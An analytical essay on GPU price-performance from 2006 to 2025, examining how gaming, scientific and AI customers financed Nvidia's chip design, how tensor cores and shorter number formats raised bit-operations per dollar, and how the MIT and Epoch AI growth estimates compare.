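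Nvidia's sales held up partly because it took customers from AMD. Nvidia's *2013 Annual Report* (2013) puts its share of the GPU market at 65%, up from 56% a year earlier. Its total revenue rose only 7% that year, which suggests that the overall market was shrinking.

A count of cards is a poor measure of the money available for design, since a $60 card for an office PC counts as much as a $600 card for games. Revenue is a better measure, though it also reflects changes in price. In early 2008, for example, Nvidia's GPU revenue was 55% higher than a year before. Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2009 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Nvidia's results call, attributes this to 42% more chips and 10% higher average prices.

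### What scientific computing bought

Laboratories wanted several things from a GPU that gamers didn't need:

- CUDA, which needed software and also some hardware in every chip.
- FP64 arithmetic, for simulations in which small rounding errors build up over millions of steps.
- Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the chip can detect and repair a bit that has flipped by accident. In a game, a flipped bit might give one pixel the wrong colour for a sixtieth of a second. In a simulation that runs for a week, it might spoil the result.
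- The Tesla cards themselves, which came with more memory and support for use in servers.

They also got better rounding. GPUs often multiply two numbers and add a third, and Nvidia's earlier chips rounded after each step. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that from 2010 on, the chips did both steps together and rounded once.

By fiscal 2010, more than 300 universities were teaching CUDA, and GPU computing already had users outside universities. Nvidia listed Chevron, General Electric's health division and General Mills among Tesla's customers. It also said that AMBER, a program for simulating molecules, ran up to 50 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. The typical speedup was probably much smaller, but even a much smaller one would have been worth paying for.

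Nvidia's accounts don't show what CUDA cost. Gross margin fell sharply in fiscal 2009, when the company was putting computing features into chips that most customers used for games, but Nvidia gives reasons other than CUDA for the fall. A defect in some laptop chips led to a $196 million warranty charge, which took about 6 points off the margin, more than half of the fall. Unsold stock and lower prices explain much of the rest.

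GeForce buyers must have paid most of what CUDA cost, because they provided most of Nvidia's revenue and the Tesla business was still small. Most of these buyers probably never ran a scientific program.

### The Fermi chip

Nvidia's Fermi chip of 2010 is the clearest case of scientific features taking up room in a gaming product. The same design went into both the GTX 480 gaming card and the Tesla cards for laboratories. It could do FP64 arithmetic at half its FP32 speed and had memory error correction.

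Gamers paid for FP64 circuits they couldn't fully use. Nvidia's driver limited the GTX 480 to a quarter of the FP64 speed its circuits could reach, but the circuits still took up chip area.

Four months later, Nvidia released the GTX 460, which used a smaller Fermi chip meant mainly for games. This chip had no error correction and ran FP64 at a twelfth of FP32 speed.

| | Chip in the GTX 480 | Chip in the GTX 460 |
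|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 3.0 billion | 1.95 billion |
| Cores on the chip | 512 | 384 |
| Transistors per core | 5.9 million | 5.1 million |
| FP64 speed relative to FP32 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The gaming chip used 13% fewer transistors per core. At that ratio, the larger chip could have had about 590 cores instead of 512 with the same number of transistors, giving it 15% more peak FP32 speed. This is only a rough estimate of how much speed gamers lost to the scientific features, because the chips also differed in other ways, such as how many cores shared each set of control circuits.

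A one-off loss of 15% would hardly matter over ten years, since it would lower growth from 30% a year to about 28%. From 2012, Nvidia also reduced the loss by using separate chips for most gaming cards and for Tesla, and the FP64 speed of the GTX 680 fell to 1/24 of its FP32 speed. The designs still shared most of their engineering, but gamers no longer had to buy all the FP64 units.

### Supercomputer orders and the cost of design

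Supercomputers made the news, but they were small orders compared with the gaming business. In a letter to shareholders, Nvidia (2011) reported that China's Tianhe-1A, then the world's fastest supercomputer, used more than 7,000 Tesla GPUs, and that the company had shipped its billionth GeForce GPU.

Titan, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee completed in 2012, was larger, with 18,688 GPUs. At a guessed price of $3,000 each, the order would have been worth $56 million, under 2% of the $3.2 billion that Nvidia's GPU division took in that fiscal year.

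Such orders couldn't have paid for a chip like Fermi, because most of the cost of a new chip comes before the first one is sold. A new GPU took hundreds of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Suppose the design cost $500 million:

| Number of chips sold | Design cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 50 million (a successful consumer generation) | $10 |
| 100,000 (several years of laboratory sales) | $5,000 |
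| 7,000 (Tianhe-1A alone) | $71,000 |

Laboratories could have ordered a simpler custom chip instead of buying GPUs. *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, a Next Platform article on a paper by Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, puts the cost of developing a custom chip at $30 million to $80 million. Spread over as many chips as Tianhe-1A had GPUs (7,000), that is $4,300 to $11,400 per chip before manufacturing.

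Thompson and Spanuth also calculated how much faster than a general-purpose chip a specialised one must be to be worth its cost. With a market of about 83,000 processors, it had to be 100 times as fast in 2000–2004, because general-purpose processors were improving so quickly that they would soon catch up. By 2008–2013 it had to be only twice as fast. Tianhe-1A and Titan together used about 26,000 GPUs, less than a third of the 83,000, so a chip made just for supercomputers would have been a risky investment even then.

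Sharing a design with GeForce solved this problem. Nvidia's *10-K* (2014) describes a "single, unified architecture" behind its products for gamers, designers and researchers. The first chips of Nvidia's next design, Kepler, went to gamers in 2012, in cards that eventually ranged from $99 to $999.

Laboratories sometimes got new chips before gamers did. The largest Kepler chip went into the Titan supercomputer in late 2012, and gamers could not buy it until February 2013, in a $999 card that Nvidia named after the supercomputer. Laboratory orders probably helped pay for the chip's early production. But Nvidia could risk designing such a large chip because it already had a consumer business.

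### Who financed the factories

Nvidia has never owned a chip factory. TSMC built the factories and recovered the cost through the prices it charged all its customers. Nvidia's research budget therefore covered chip design but not the development of new process nodes.

The factories were too expensive for GPU makers to finance alone. A new leading-edge factory cost about $7 billion in 2017, according to an industry estimate in The Next Platform, and the cost had risen 11% a year for 25 years. Nvidia spent $2.8 billion on producing its products in fiscal 2017, including chips, memory, packaging and testing. Even if all of that had gone to TSMC, it would have been less than a tenth of TSMC's 2016 revenue of about $29 billion.

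GPU makers also helped by being among the first to use new nodes. Factories produce many faulty chips when a node is new, and early customers put up with shortages while engineers fix the process. In fiscal 2010, TSMC had trouble making enough working copies of Nvidia's first 40 nm chips, and Nvidia had to ration them among its customers.

Phone makers later took over this role. In 2011, Nvidia expected phone makers to sell 2.5 billion mobile computers a year "within just few years". People bought only roughly 1.5 billion smartphones in 2016, but that was still more than all the GeForce GPUs Nvidia had shipped by 2011. A phone's main chip is smaller than a large GPU. At 100 mm² each, 1.5 billion phone chips cover 150 billion mm², while 50 million GPUs at 300 mm² cover 15 billion. Many cheap phones used older nodes, which narrows the gap, but phone makers were still clearly the bigger customers.

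Phone chips also used new manufacturing processes before GPUs did. Apple's phone chips used TSMC's 20 nm process, which GPUs skipped, in 2014 and its 16 nm process in 2015, a year before the GTX 1080. By then phone buyers were paying for the early problems with a new process, and GPU makers got one that already worked. This probably helped GPU price-performance, but it also meant that GPU makers adopted new processes later.

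The number of companies that could afford to stay at the leading edge fell from 25 in 2002 to four by about 2018. Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which better chips attract more buyers, whose money pays for the next factory. If customers leave the newest nodes, the cycle slows for those who remain. GPU buyers benefited from this cycle in 2006–2016, but they were too small a part of it to sustain it alone.

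### Testing whether price-performance followed demand

From fiscal 2007 to fiscal 2017, Nvidia's revenue rose 2.3-fold (8% a year) and its research spending rose 2.6-fold (10% a year). Price-performance rose 14-fold, or about 30% a year, while the number of desktop cards sold did not rise. The fact that spending and price-performance both rose is not enough to conclude that more money produced better cards.

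Any two things that rise over a decade will seem related. The logarithm of Nvidia's revenue has a correlation of 0.85 with the calendar year, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. It would have the same correlation with the logarithm of anything that grew at a constant rate, whether price-performance or a bank deposit.

Comparing growth rates over shorter periods is a better test. If demand drove progress with little delay, price-performance should have grown fastest when revenue did. The table uses the launch prices of Nvidia's flagship GPUs and the company's revenue in the fiscal years when they came out.

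| Period | Revenue growth per year | Price-performance growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX to GTX 280 (2006 to 2008) | 6% | 38% |
| GTX 280 to GTX 480 (2008 to 2010) | 2% | 81% |
| GTX 480 to GTX 680 (2010 to 2012) | 10% | 55% |
| GTX 680 to GTX 980 (2012 to 2014) | 5% | 14% |
| GTX 980 to GTX 1080 (2014 to 2016) | 21% | 34% |

Price-performance grew fastest when revenue grew most slowly, but the correlation between the two is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with only five periods. The correlation stays slightly negative if the GTX 280 is counted at its reduced price from the 2008 price war.

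The recession of 2008–09 is the nearest thing to an experiment on how lower sales affect progress. Nvidia sold over 20% fewer desktop GPUs in fiscal 2009 than the year before, and its desktop GPU revenue fell 29%. But growth in price-performance didn't slow. AMD's top card offered 4.0 gigaflops per dollar in June 2008 and 7.2 in September 2009, an increase of almost 60% a year.

A slump might not slow price-performance gains in the same year, for at least two reasons. Weak demand lowers prices, which immediately raises FLOP/s per dollar. Nvidia reported falling prices for its main desktop GPUs in fiscal 2010. Chips also take years to design, so the cards of 2009 were developed with earlier research budgets.

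Nvidia also kept increasing its research spending during the slump, by 24% in fiscal 2009 and 6% in fiscal 2010, despite operating losses in both years. It could afford this because it had earned $836 million in fiscal 2008 and still had over $1.2 billion in cash and securities at the low point. A company with savings can keep paying its engineers through two bad years, so this is weak evidence of what would happen to research if the company lost customers for ten years.

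Better cards can also increase revenue, as they did, at least at first, in two of Nvidia's fiscal years. In fiscal 2008, its GPU revenue rose 47%, which the company credited to its GeForce 8 cards. In fiscal 2017, its gaming revenue rose 44%, which it credited to the GTX 1080's generation.

### Whether the progress would have come anyway

One reading of this record is that demand drove the progress. Nvidia's customers were paying for more than $1 billion of research a year by the end of the decade. The history of CPUs supports this view, because better factories evidently didn't guarantee cheaper computing. According to US government figures in The Next Platform, performance per dollar for microprocessors grew 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and only 8% in 2008–2013. Intel's manufacturing was at least as good as TSMC's in those last years, yet GPU price-performance kept growing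 at close to 30% a year.

The comparison has weaknesses. The government figures may understate progress, because Intel largely stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips around 2006. GPUs can also turn extra transistors into speed just by adding cores, while most CPU programs of the time couldn't use many cores. Intel also had little competition by then, so some of the difference may come from pricing rather than engineering.

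The other reading is that manufacturing progress would have come anyway, and GPU makers used it. Most of the growth in price-performance came from cheaper transistors, and buyers of phones and PCs paid for most of those. Nvidia's revenue was about $4.1 billion in both fiscal 2008 and fiscal 2014, but its cards improved enormously in between. So price-performance could keep growing without revenue growth, but it may still have depended on the $4 billion a year.

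AMD's research budget shrank by almost half, and the price-performance of its flagships improved 22% a year from mid-2008 to 2016, against 38% for Nvidia's. That fits the view that research money matters. But AMD started from much better price-performance in 2008, and in 2016 its RX 480 still offered 1.6 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the GTX 1080. Customers may have gained as much from AMD accepting lower profits as from its research.

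Ten years of data can't settle who paid for the progress, because there were only about six generations of cards, and new nodes, research budgets and prices often changed together. The data do rule out the simple idea that a 10% fall in GPU sales quickly slows price-performance gains by a similar proportion. They can't show what losing half the customers for good would have done, because that never happened.

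The most plausible account combines the two readings. Transistors would have become cheaper at nearly the same rate with far fewer GPU buyers, but someone still had to pay to turn them into GPUs. A rough guess is that half the research money would have produced half the yearly design gains. Since design contributed 5% to 10% a year, total growth would then have fallen from 30% to between 24% and 27%. The guess doesn't hold for deeper cuts, because moving a GPU to a new node costs a great deal even if the design hardly changes. A company that couldn't afford the move would have had to keep using its old transistors, however cheap the new ones were.

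## Measuring what AI-specific design added

AI companies replaced gamers as Nvidia's main customers in the decade after 2016, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to suit them. To measure what the redesign added, it works better to start with the hardware and then look at prices than to subtract the baseline from the growth rate for AI chips. Subtraction won't isolate the redesign's effect, partly because the baseline covers gaming cards and the newer figures cover data-centre chips.

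### When the baseline should end

Four events could mark the point where AI began to shape GPUs.

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects in photographs, won the ImageNet competition. Its developers had trained it on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. AlexNet was small by later standards, with eight layers and almost 60 million parameters according to NVIDIA (2017). It showed that gaming cards were good for training neural networks, but Nvidia had released the GTX 580 two years earlier and had not designed it for that purpose.

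The second event is the 2014 release of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of ready-made routines for neural networks. The Next Platform's *A Peek Into The Future Of AI Inference At Nvidia* (2023) traces it to a December 2011 Google paper in which 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores learned to identify cats. Nvidia's researchers repeated the work on 48 GPUs, using what later became cuDNN. The library made existing cards more useful for AI but did not change their peak speed or price.

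GPU hardware began to reflect AI's needs in 2016 with the Tesla P100, a data-centre card that ran FP16 at twice its FP32 speed. The V100 followed in 2017 with the first tensor cores.

Nvidia's accounts for these years don't separate AI from other sales. The closest figure is data-centre revenue, which includes GPUs for scientific simulations and leaves out gaming cards that AI researchers bought:

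| Event | Nvidia's fiscal year | Data centres' share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2013 | Not reported (5% a year later) |
| cuDNN, 2014 | 2015 | 7% |
| P100, 2016 | 2017 | 12% |
| V100, 2017 | 2018 | 20% |

We can refit the earlier estimate for flagship gaming cards with different final years to see how much the end date matters. The 2017 row adds the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti ($699) and the Radeon RX Vega 64 ($499).

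| Last year in the fit | Growth per year, cards from 2006 on | Growth per year, cards from mid-2008 on |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 51% | 36% |
| 2014 | 39% | 28% |
| 2016 | 36% | 29% |
| 2017 | 33% | 28% |

Ending the series in 2012 raises the growth rate a lot, but mostly because it leaves only six or eight cards and gives more weight to the jump in value around 2008. If the series starts in mid-2008, the choice among the later end dates hardly matters.

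The end of 2016 seems the best cut-off. Ending in 2012 or 2014 would discard good data to exclude AI buyers, who bought very few chips at the time. There is a case for 2017, since the IEEE Computer Society notes that tensor cores reached gaming cards only in 2018. But by 2017 data centres brought in a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, and cryptocurrency miners were distorting prices.

### How a tensor core saves transistors and energy

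Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) gives 16 results, each the sum of four products. This takes 16 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds, each a multiplication followed by an addition. An ordinary GPU core does one multiply-add per clock cycle, while a tensor core does all 64 in one cycle.

The V100 has 640 tensor cores running at up to 1.53 GHz. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, as before, its peak speed is

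640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 trillion FLOP/s, or 125 teraflops

Its 5,120 ordinary cores reach 15.7 teraflops in FP32.

Some of the saving comes from using shorter numbers. The tensor core multiplies FP16 numbers but adds the products in FP32 so that rounding errors don't build up. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, lists the energy each operation uses on an old 45 nm process, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule).

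| Operation | Energy | Circuit area |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 pJ | 7,700 µm² |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 pJ | 1,640 µm² |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 pJ | 4,184 µm² |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 pJ | 1,360 µm² |

An FP32 multiplication and addition together take up 11,884 µm² and use 4.6 pJ. Doing only the multiplication in FP16 reduces these to 5,824 µm² and 2.0 pJ, about half.

The saving in energy from larger instructions is much bigger. Before a core can calculate anything, the chip has to fetch an instruction, work out what it means and fetch the numbers it applies to. Dally puts this overhead at 30 pJ. A single FP16 multiply-add uses only 1.5 pJ, so the overhead is 20 times the cost of the arithmetic. A matrix instruction has the same overhead but does far more work, with about 110 pJ of arithmetic. If it covers the 64 multiply-adds of one tensor-core step, the energy for each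 is

(110 + 30) ÷ 64 ≈ 2.2 pJ, compared with 1.5 + 30 = 31.5 pJ for a separate instruction

That is a 14-fold saving. (Dally's slide gives the overhead of the matrix instruction as 22%, which is roughly its share of the total energy, while the figure for the single multiply-add compares it with the arithmetic alone.)

The overhead doesn't grow partly because the tensor core reuses its inputs. Sixty-four separate multiply-adds need three numbers each, or 192 in total. The matrix version needs only the 48 numbers in its three 4 × 4 matrices because it uses the same numbers in several sums. The core also needs fewer wires and less control circuitry for each multiplier, so it does more arithmetic per transistor as well as per joule.

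The V100's 300-watt power rating gives a rough estimate of its energy use per operation. At full speed, the card uses at most 38 pJ for each FP32 multiply-add, but under 5 pJ for each tensor-core multiply-add.

### What the V100 gained over the P100

The specifications in Nvidia's white paper show how large the jump was:

| | P100 | V100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 21.1 billion | 1.4 |
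| Rated power | 300 W | 300 W | 1.0 |
| FP32 speed | 10.6 teraflops | 15.7 teraflops | 1.5 |
| Fastest FP16 speed | 21.2 teraflops | 125 teraflops | 5.9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 732 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.2 |

(These are the figures for the V100's server module. NVIDIA lists 14 and 112 teraflops for the version that plugs into an ordinary slot.)

Nvidia advertised the V100 as 12 times as fast as the P100 for training neural networks and 6 times as fast for inference (running a trained network). The figures differ because they use different baselines. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) compares the V100's tensor cores with the P100's FP32 speed for training and with its FP16 speed for inference. A lab that already trained in FP16 on the P100 would have seen a speedup closer to sixfold.

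The best way to isolate the tensor core's effect is to compare the two kinds of core within the V100. Its tensor cores are 8 times as fast as its ordinary cores are in FP32. The ordinary cores run FP16 at twice their FP32 speed, so the shorter number format accounts for a factor of 2 and the tensor cores for the remaining factor of 4.

Nvidia says tensor cores came "at only modest area and power costs", and the transistor counts support the claim about area. The V100 has about 243 ordinary cores per billion transistors and the P100 has 234, so Nvidia didn't have to give up ordinary cores to fit in the tensor cores.

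Real programs gained less than the peak figures suggest. In Nvidia's own tests, large matrix multiplications ran a little over 9 times as fast on the V100's tensor cores as on the P100 in FP32, not the 12 times that the peak figures suggest. AI Impacts quotes a blogger, Grigory Sapunov, who knew of nobody who had come close to the peak on a real task. Memory bandwidth is one likely reason. It rose only 1.2-fold, so to stay at full speed the V100 has to do about five times as many operations per byte fetched as the P100.

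### Dally's thousandfold gain and Huang's law

In his 2023 talk, Dally said that a single Nvidia chip had become about 1,000 times as fast at inference in ten years. His chart starts with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He divided the gain into four factors, which multiply to 1,000. Because they multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms:

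| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions, including those for tensor cores | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Many of a trained network's weights (the numbers it multiplies its inputs by) are close to zero, and developers can often set half of the weights to zero without losing accuracy. From 2020 on, Nvidia's tensor cores could run twice as fast if at least two of every four neighbouring weights were zero. Many analysts leave out this factor of 2 because developers have to prepare the network this way first.

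The other factors are less certain than the table suggests. The Next Platform, writing about an earlier version of the talk, credits shorter formats with only a factor of 4, because numbers went from 32 bits to 8, and credits design with a factor of 100. Dally's 16 is probably 4 squared, since StatNano (2023) reports that he told the audience the energy for a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits. Both counts are reasonable, since the 4 measures how much shorter the numbers are and the 16 measures how much less energy the circuits use.

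The manufacturing factor of 2.5 is much too low for estimating what would have happened without AI. The H100's ordinary cores reach about 67 teraflops in FP32, 17 times the K20X's speed, without shorter number formats, tensor cores or sparsity. Manufacturing made most of that speedup possible by raising the number of transistors from about 7 billion to 80 billion. Dally doesn't list the extra transistors separately, so his factor for complex instructions presumably includes some of them. Dividing 1,000 by 17 instead leaves a factor of about 60 for AI-specific features: 4 for shorter numbers, 2 for sparsity and 7.5 for tensor cores.

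This gain is also per chip, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the launch price of Nvidia's top data-centre GPUs rose about 23% a year. If the K20X and H100 followed that trend, the price rose almost eightfold in ten years and the gain per dollar was about 130-fold, or 63% a year. Excluding sparsity and the shorter number formats reduces the gain per dollar to 16-fold, or about 32% a year, which is close to the baseline.

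People call this kind of progress Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, credits the name to the magazine IEEE Spectrum and its popularity to a Wall Street Journal column. It has never had one fixed rate:

- The column, which The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes, says that AI chips more than double in performance every two years. That is at least 41% a year.
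- Dally's thousandfold gain in ten years is a doubling every year.
- Huang's own version from 2024 claims 1,000-fold in eight years, or about 138% a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the 2024 version compares a P100 using 16-bit numbers with a B200 using 4-bit numbers and sparsity. They add that numbers can't keep getting shorter. Removing a factor of 4 for number length and 2 for sparsity leaves a gain of about 130 times, or 84% a year.

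Some of the rest comes from using more silicon. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) added the B200, which was five times as fast as the H100, to his chart. He attributed a factor of 2 to 4-bit numbers, another 2 to joining two large chips, and about 1.2 to manufacturing. Joining two chips makes the product faster but doesn't necessarily lower the price of computing.

### Putting both eras in bit-operations

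The growth rate of price-performance for AI-era chips depends heavily on the number format. AI Impacts' estimates for GPUs up to early 2020 convert to about 15% a year for FP32, 26% for FP16 and 58% for FP16 multiply-adds. AI Impacts suspected that FP16 was "catching up" as makers gave it more room on the chip.

Bit-operations per second put the formats on one scale:

bit-operations per second = operations per second × bits per number

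US export rules use the same measure, under the name "total processing performance", to decide which chips companies may sell to China. Analysts leave out sparsity and use whichever format gives a chip its highest score. For the cards of 2006 to 2016 that is FP32, so their FLOP/s only need multiplying by 32:

- The 8800 GTX did 346 billion × 32 ≈ 11 trillion bit-operations per second, or 18 billion per dollar.
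- The GTX 1080 did 8,873 billion × 32 ≈ 284 trillion, or 474 billion per dollar.

The growth rate between these two cards is still 40% a year.

Short numbers keep some of their advantage even when performance is measured in bit-operations. In Dally's figures, an 8-bit multiplier takes up a twelfth of the area of a 32-bit one but counts for a quarter as many bit-operations. A chipmaker can therefore triple the score per unit of multiplier area by switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. This helps AI, which can use the short numbers, but not a physicist who needs FP64.

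The table shows why it would be a mistake to join the two eras into one series, even though both can be measured in the same unit. It uses 2025 dollars, and the figures for AI chips come from Epoch AI or are calculated from its ratios.

| Chip | Date | Billions of bit-operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | 11 |
| GeForce GTX 1080 | 2016 | 350 |
| Radeon RX 480 | 2016 | 580 |
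| Tesla P100 | 2016 | 38 |
| Average AI chip sold | Early 2023 | 560 |
| Average AI chip sold | End of 2025 | 1,400 |

A $239 gaming card from 2016 offered as many bit-operations per dollar as the average AI chip of early 2023. AI chips had improved a great deal by then, but data-centre products cost far more for the same arithmetic. The P100 provided about a ninth as much arithmetic per dollar as the GTX 1080 of the same year, partly because its buyers were also paying for FP64, faster memory and links between GPUs.

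The measured growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting card. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 1,400 billion bit-operations per second per dollar. That represents growth of 49% a year from the P100, but 17% a year from the GTX 1080.

### Why MIT and Epoch AI get different rates

Two recent studies give the most useful growth rates for AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that performance per dollar grew 31% a year in FP32 and 41% in FP16, or 40% and 50% with sparsity. Epoch AI (2026) finds growth of 49% a year since 2023, and its *Trends in AI* dashboard still gave that figure in November 2026.

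These results look further apart than they are, because the studies measure different things:

| | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2007 to 2025 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Chips | 68 Nvidia GPUs with known prices | 24 chips from several makers |
| Weighting | Each model counts equally | Chips count in proportion to spending |
| Measure of speed | FP32 or FP16 | Bit-operations in the best format |
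| Prices | Launch prices in ordinary dollars | Estimated purchase prices in 2025 dollars |

Without adjusting for inflation, Epoch AI's rate is 45%, four percentage points above MIT's figure for FP16. The 49% estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, so the two studies barely disagree.

Del Sozzo and colleagues explain why their results differ from Epoch AI's older work from 2023 and 2024, which found growth of 30% a year per dollar in both formats. That work covered about 170 devices of many kinds and kept tensor cores and ordinary cores in separate series. The MIT team combines them because both compete for space on the same chip. The combined series is the better guide for someone buying chips to train neural networks, but measuring what tensor cores added requires the separate ones.

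The MIT figure of 31% for FP32 is close to the 30% baseline largely by coincidence. From 2020 on, the team's FP32 speeds are for tensor cores using TF32, a format that Nvidia made for AI. TF32 covers the same range as FP32 but keeps only about as many digits as FP16. The performance per dollar of ordinary FP32 cores grew much more slowly, by about 16% a year, from 0.23 gigaflops per dollar for the Tesla C870 in 2007, which cost about $1,500, to 2.2 for the H100 at Epoch AI's 2023 price of $30,000.

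Converting the MIT figure for FP16 to bit-operations also lowers it. The series uses FP32 speeds before 2016, so switching to FP16 doubles the operation count without adding any bit-operations. Removing that doubling would reduce annual growth from 41% to roughly 33–36%.

Prices are the weakest part of both studies. Big customers negotiate discounts that nobody publishes. The MIT team left out a third of its cards, which would distort the growth rate if those cards' prices were unusual for their year, and outsiders can't check whether they were. Epoch AI has to estimate most of its prices, and it uses one price for the life of each chip except the H100.

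The 49% also depends on a short window that includes one large jump. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The 49% therefore probably overstates the long-run rate.

### How much of the extra growth is design

Comparing the P100 with the GB300 is a better test because they are nine years apart. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 delivers about 200 times the P100's performance for 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. At the baseline rate of 32% a year after inflation, performance per dollar would have grown 12-fold in nine years. The gain in the AI era was therefore about three times the baseline gain.

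To find out where the gain came from, we can split it into two parts:

bit-operations per dollar = bit-operations per transistor × transistors per dollar

The GB300 has 208 billion transistors, 13.6 times as many as the P100. Bit-operations per transistor therefore rose about 15-fold (200 ÷ 13.6), and transistors per dollar rose about 2.5-fold (13.6 ÷ 5.5).

| | Gain, P100 to GB300 | Growth per year |
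|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations per transistor | 15 | 35% |
| Transistors per dollar | 2.5 | 11% |
| Bit-operations per dollar | 37 | 49% |

This is almost the reverse of the baseline period, when cheaper transistors brought most of the growth and design added 5% to 10% a year. Nine years of design gains at those rates would have raised performance per transistor by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. The remaining six- to ninefold gain is a fair estimate of what AI-specific design added, although it includes some increase in clock speed.

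Design therefore accounts for more than the whole excess over the baseline. Buyers saw only a threefold excess because transistors got cheaper more slowly than before, partly because profit margins rose. Nvidia's gross margin went from 58.8% in fiscal 2017 to 74.8% in late 2026, so buyers went from paying $2.43 to paying $3.97 for every dollar a chip cost to make. If these two chips followed the company average, margins raised the price by a factor of 1.6. Without that increase, transistors per dollar would have grown about 17% a year. The GB300 also has far more memory than the P100, which adds to its price but not to its bit-operations.

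The design gains came in a few jumps:

| Chip | Year | Number length | Thousands of bit-operations per second per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 bits | 22 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 bits | 95 |
| A100 | 2020 | 8 bits | 92 |
| H100 | 2022 | 8 bits | 200 |
| B300 | 2025 | 8 bits | 173 |
| B300 | 2025 | 4 bits | 269 |

The first tensor cores quadrupled the score in one year, and it then stayed flat for three years. The B300, which belongs to the same generation as the GB300, beats the H100 only with 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that it processes 4-bit numbers about three times as fast as 8-bit ones, while the usual ratio is two. Without 4-bit numbers, the GB300 would be about 24 times as cost-effective as the P100, instead of 37 times.

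Design explains less of the growth since 2023. The GB300 offers 2.9 times as many bit-operations per dollar as an H100 did at its 2023 price. That gain has three parts:

- The H100 itself became 1.25 times as good value by 2025, because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose.
- The GB300 has about 1.6 times as many transistors per dollar as an H100 at the 2025 price. Since Nvidia makes both on closely related processes, much of this probably reflects pricing.
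- It does about 1.4 times as many bit-operations per transistor, all of it thanks to 4-bit numbers.

By this count, design brought about a third of the gain.

Product mix had a smaller effect. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as many bit-operations per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. A shift in spending towards Google's chips would therefore look like progress. There was little sign of such a shift by the end of 2025. Between the first and last quarters of the data, the average for Nvidia's main chips grew 46% a year, compared with 40% for all chips together. Export rules lowered the average by 9% in early 2025, when about a tenth of spending went to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for China.

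The effect of scale is the hardest to measure. AI orders may have helped pay for new factories and faster releases, but transistors per dollar grew more slowly with those orders than before them. Shrinking transistors had also become harder and more expensive, so progress might have been even slower without the AI money, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

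## Checking the baseline against gaming cards sold since 2016

Gaming cards sold after 2016 can serve as a rough control group for the baseline, because gamers still buy them and their performance can be measured on ordinary FP32 arithmetic, ignoring their tensor cores. If the old trend had continued in markets without AI demand, the price-performance of these cards should have improved by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 17%.

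AI has changed the gaming market too, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown would have happened without AI. The best-known published chart, from Our World in Data, leaves out most of the gaming cards needed for this comparison because it includes only GPUs that were used to train large AI models or designed for machine learning.

### Price and speed since 2016

The twelve cards below are well-known Nvidia and AMD gaming cards. Speeds are peak FP32 rates at the boost clock, as the makers count them, and prices are launch prices.

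| Card | Launch | Price | Peak gigaflops | Gigaflops per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 1080 | May 2016 | $599 | 8,873 | 14.8 |
| Radeon RX 480 | June 2016 | $239 | 5,834 | 24.4 |
| Radeon RX 5700 XT | July 2019 | $399 | 9,754 | 24.4 |
| GeForce RTX 2080 Super | July 2019 | $699 | 11,100 | 15.9 |
| GeForce RTX 3080 | September 2020 | $699 | 29,800 | 42.6 |
| Radeon RX 6800 XT | November 2020 | $649 | 20,740 | 32.0 |
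| GeForce RTX 4090 | October 2022 | $1,600 | 82,600 | 51.6 |
| GeForce RTX 4080 | November 2022 | $1,199 | 48,700 | 40.6 |
| Radeon RX 7600 | May 2023 | $270 | 21,500 | 79.6 |
| GeForce RTX 5080 | January 2025 | $999 | 56,300 | 56.4 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | 104,800 | 52.4 |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT | March 2025 | $599 | 48,700 | 81.3 |

The speeds of the RTX 40 and 50 cards come from Nvidia's white paper on the RTX 50 series, and the prices of the two RTX 50 cards come from The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. The RTX 50 series was still Nvidia's newest gaming generation in late 2026.

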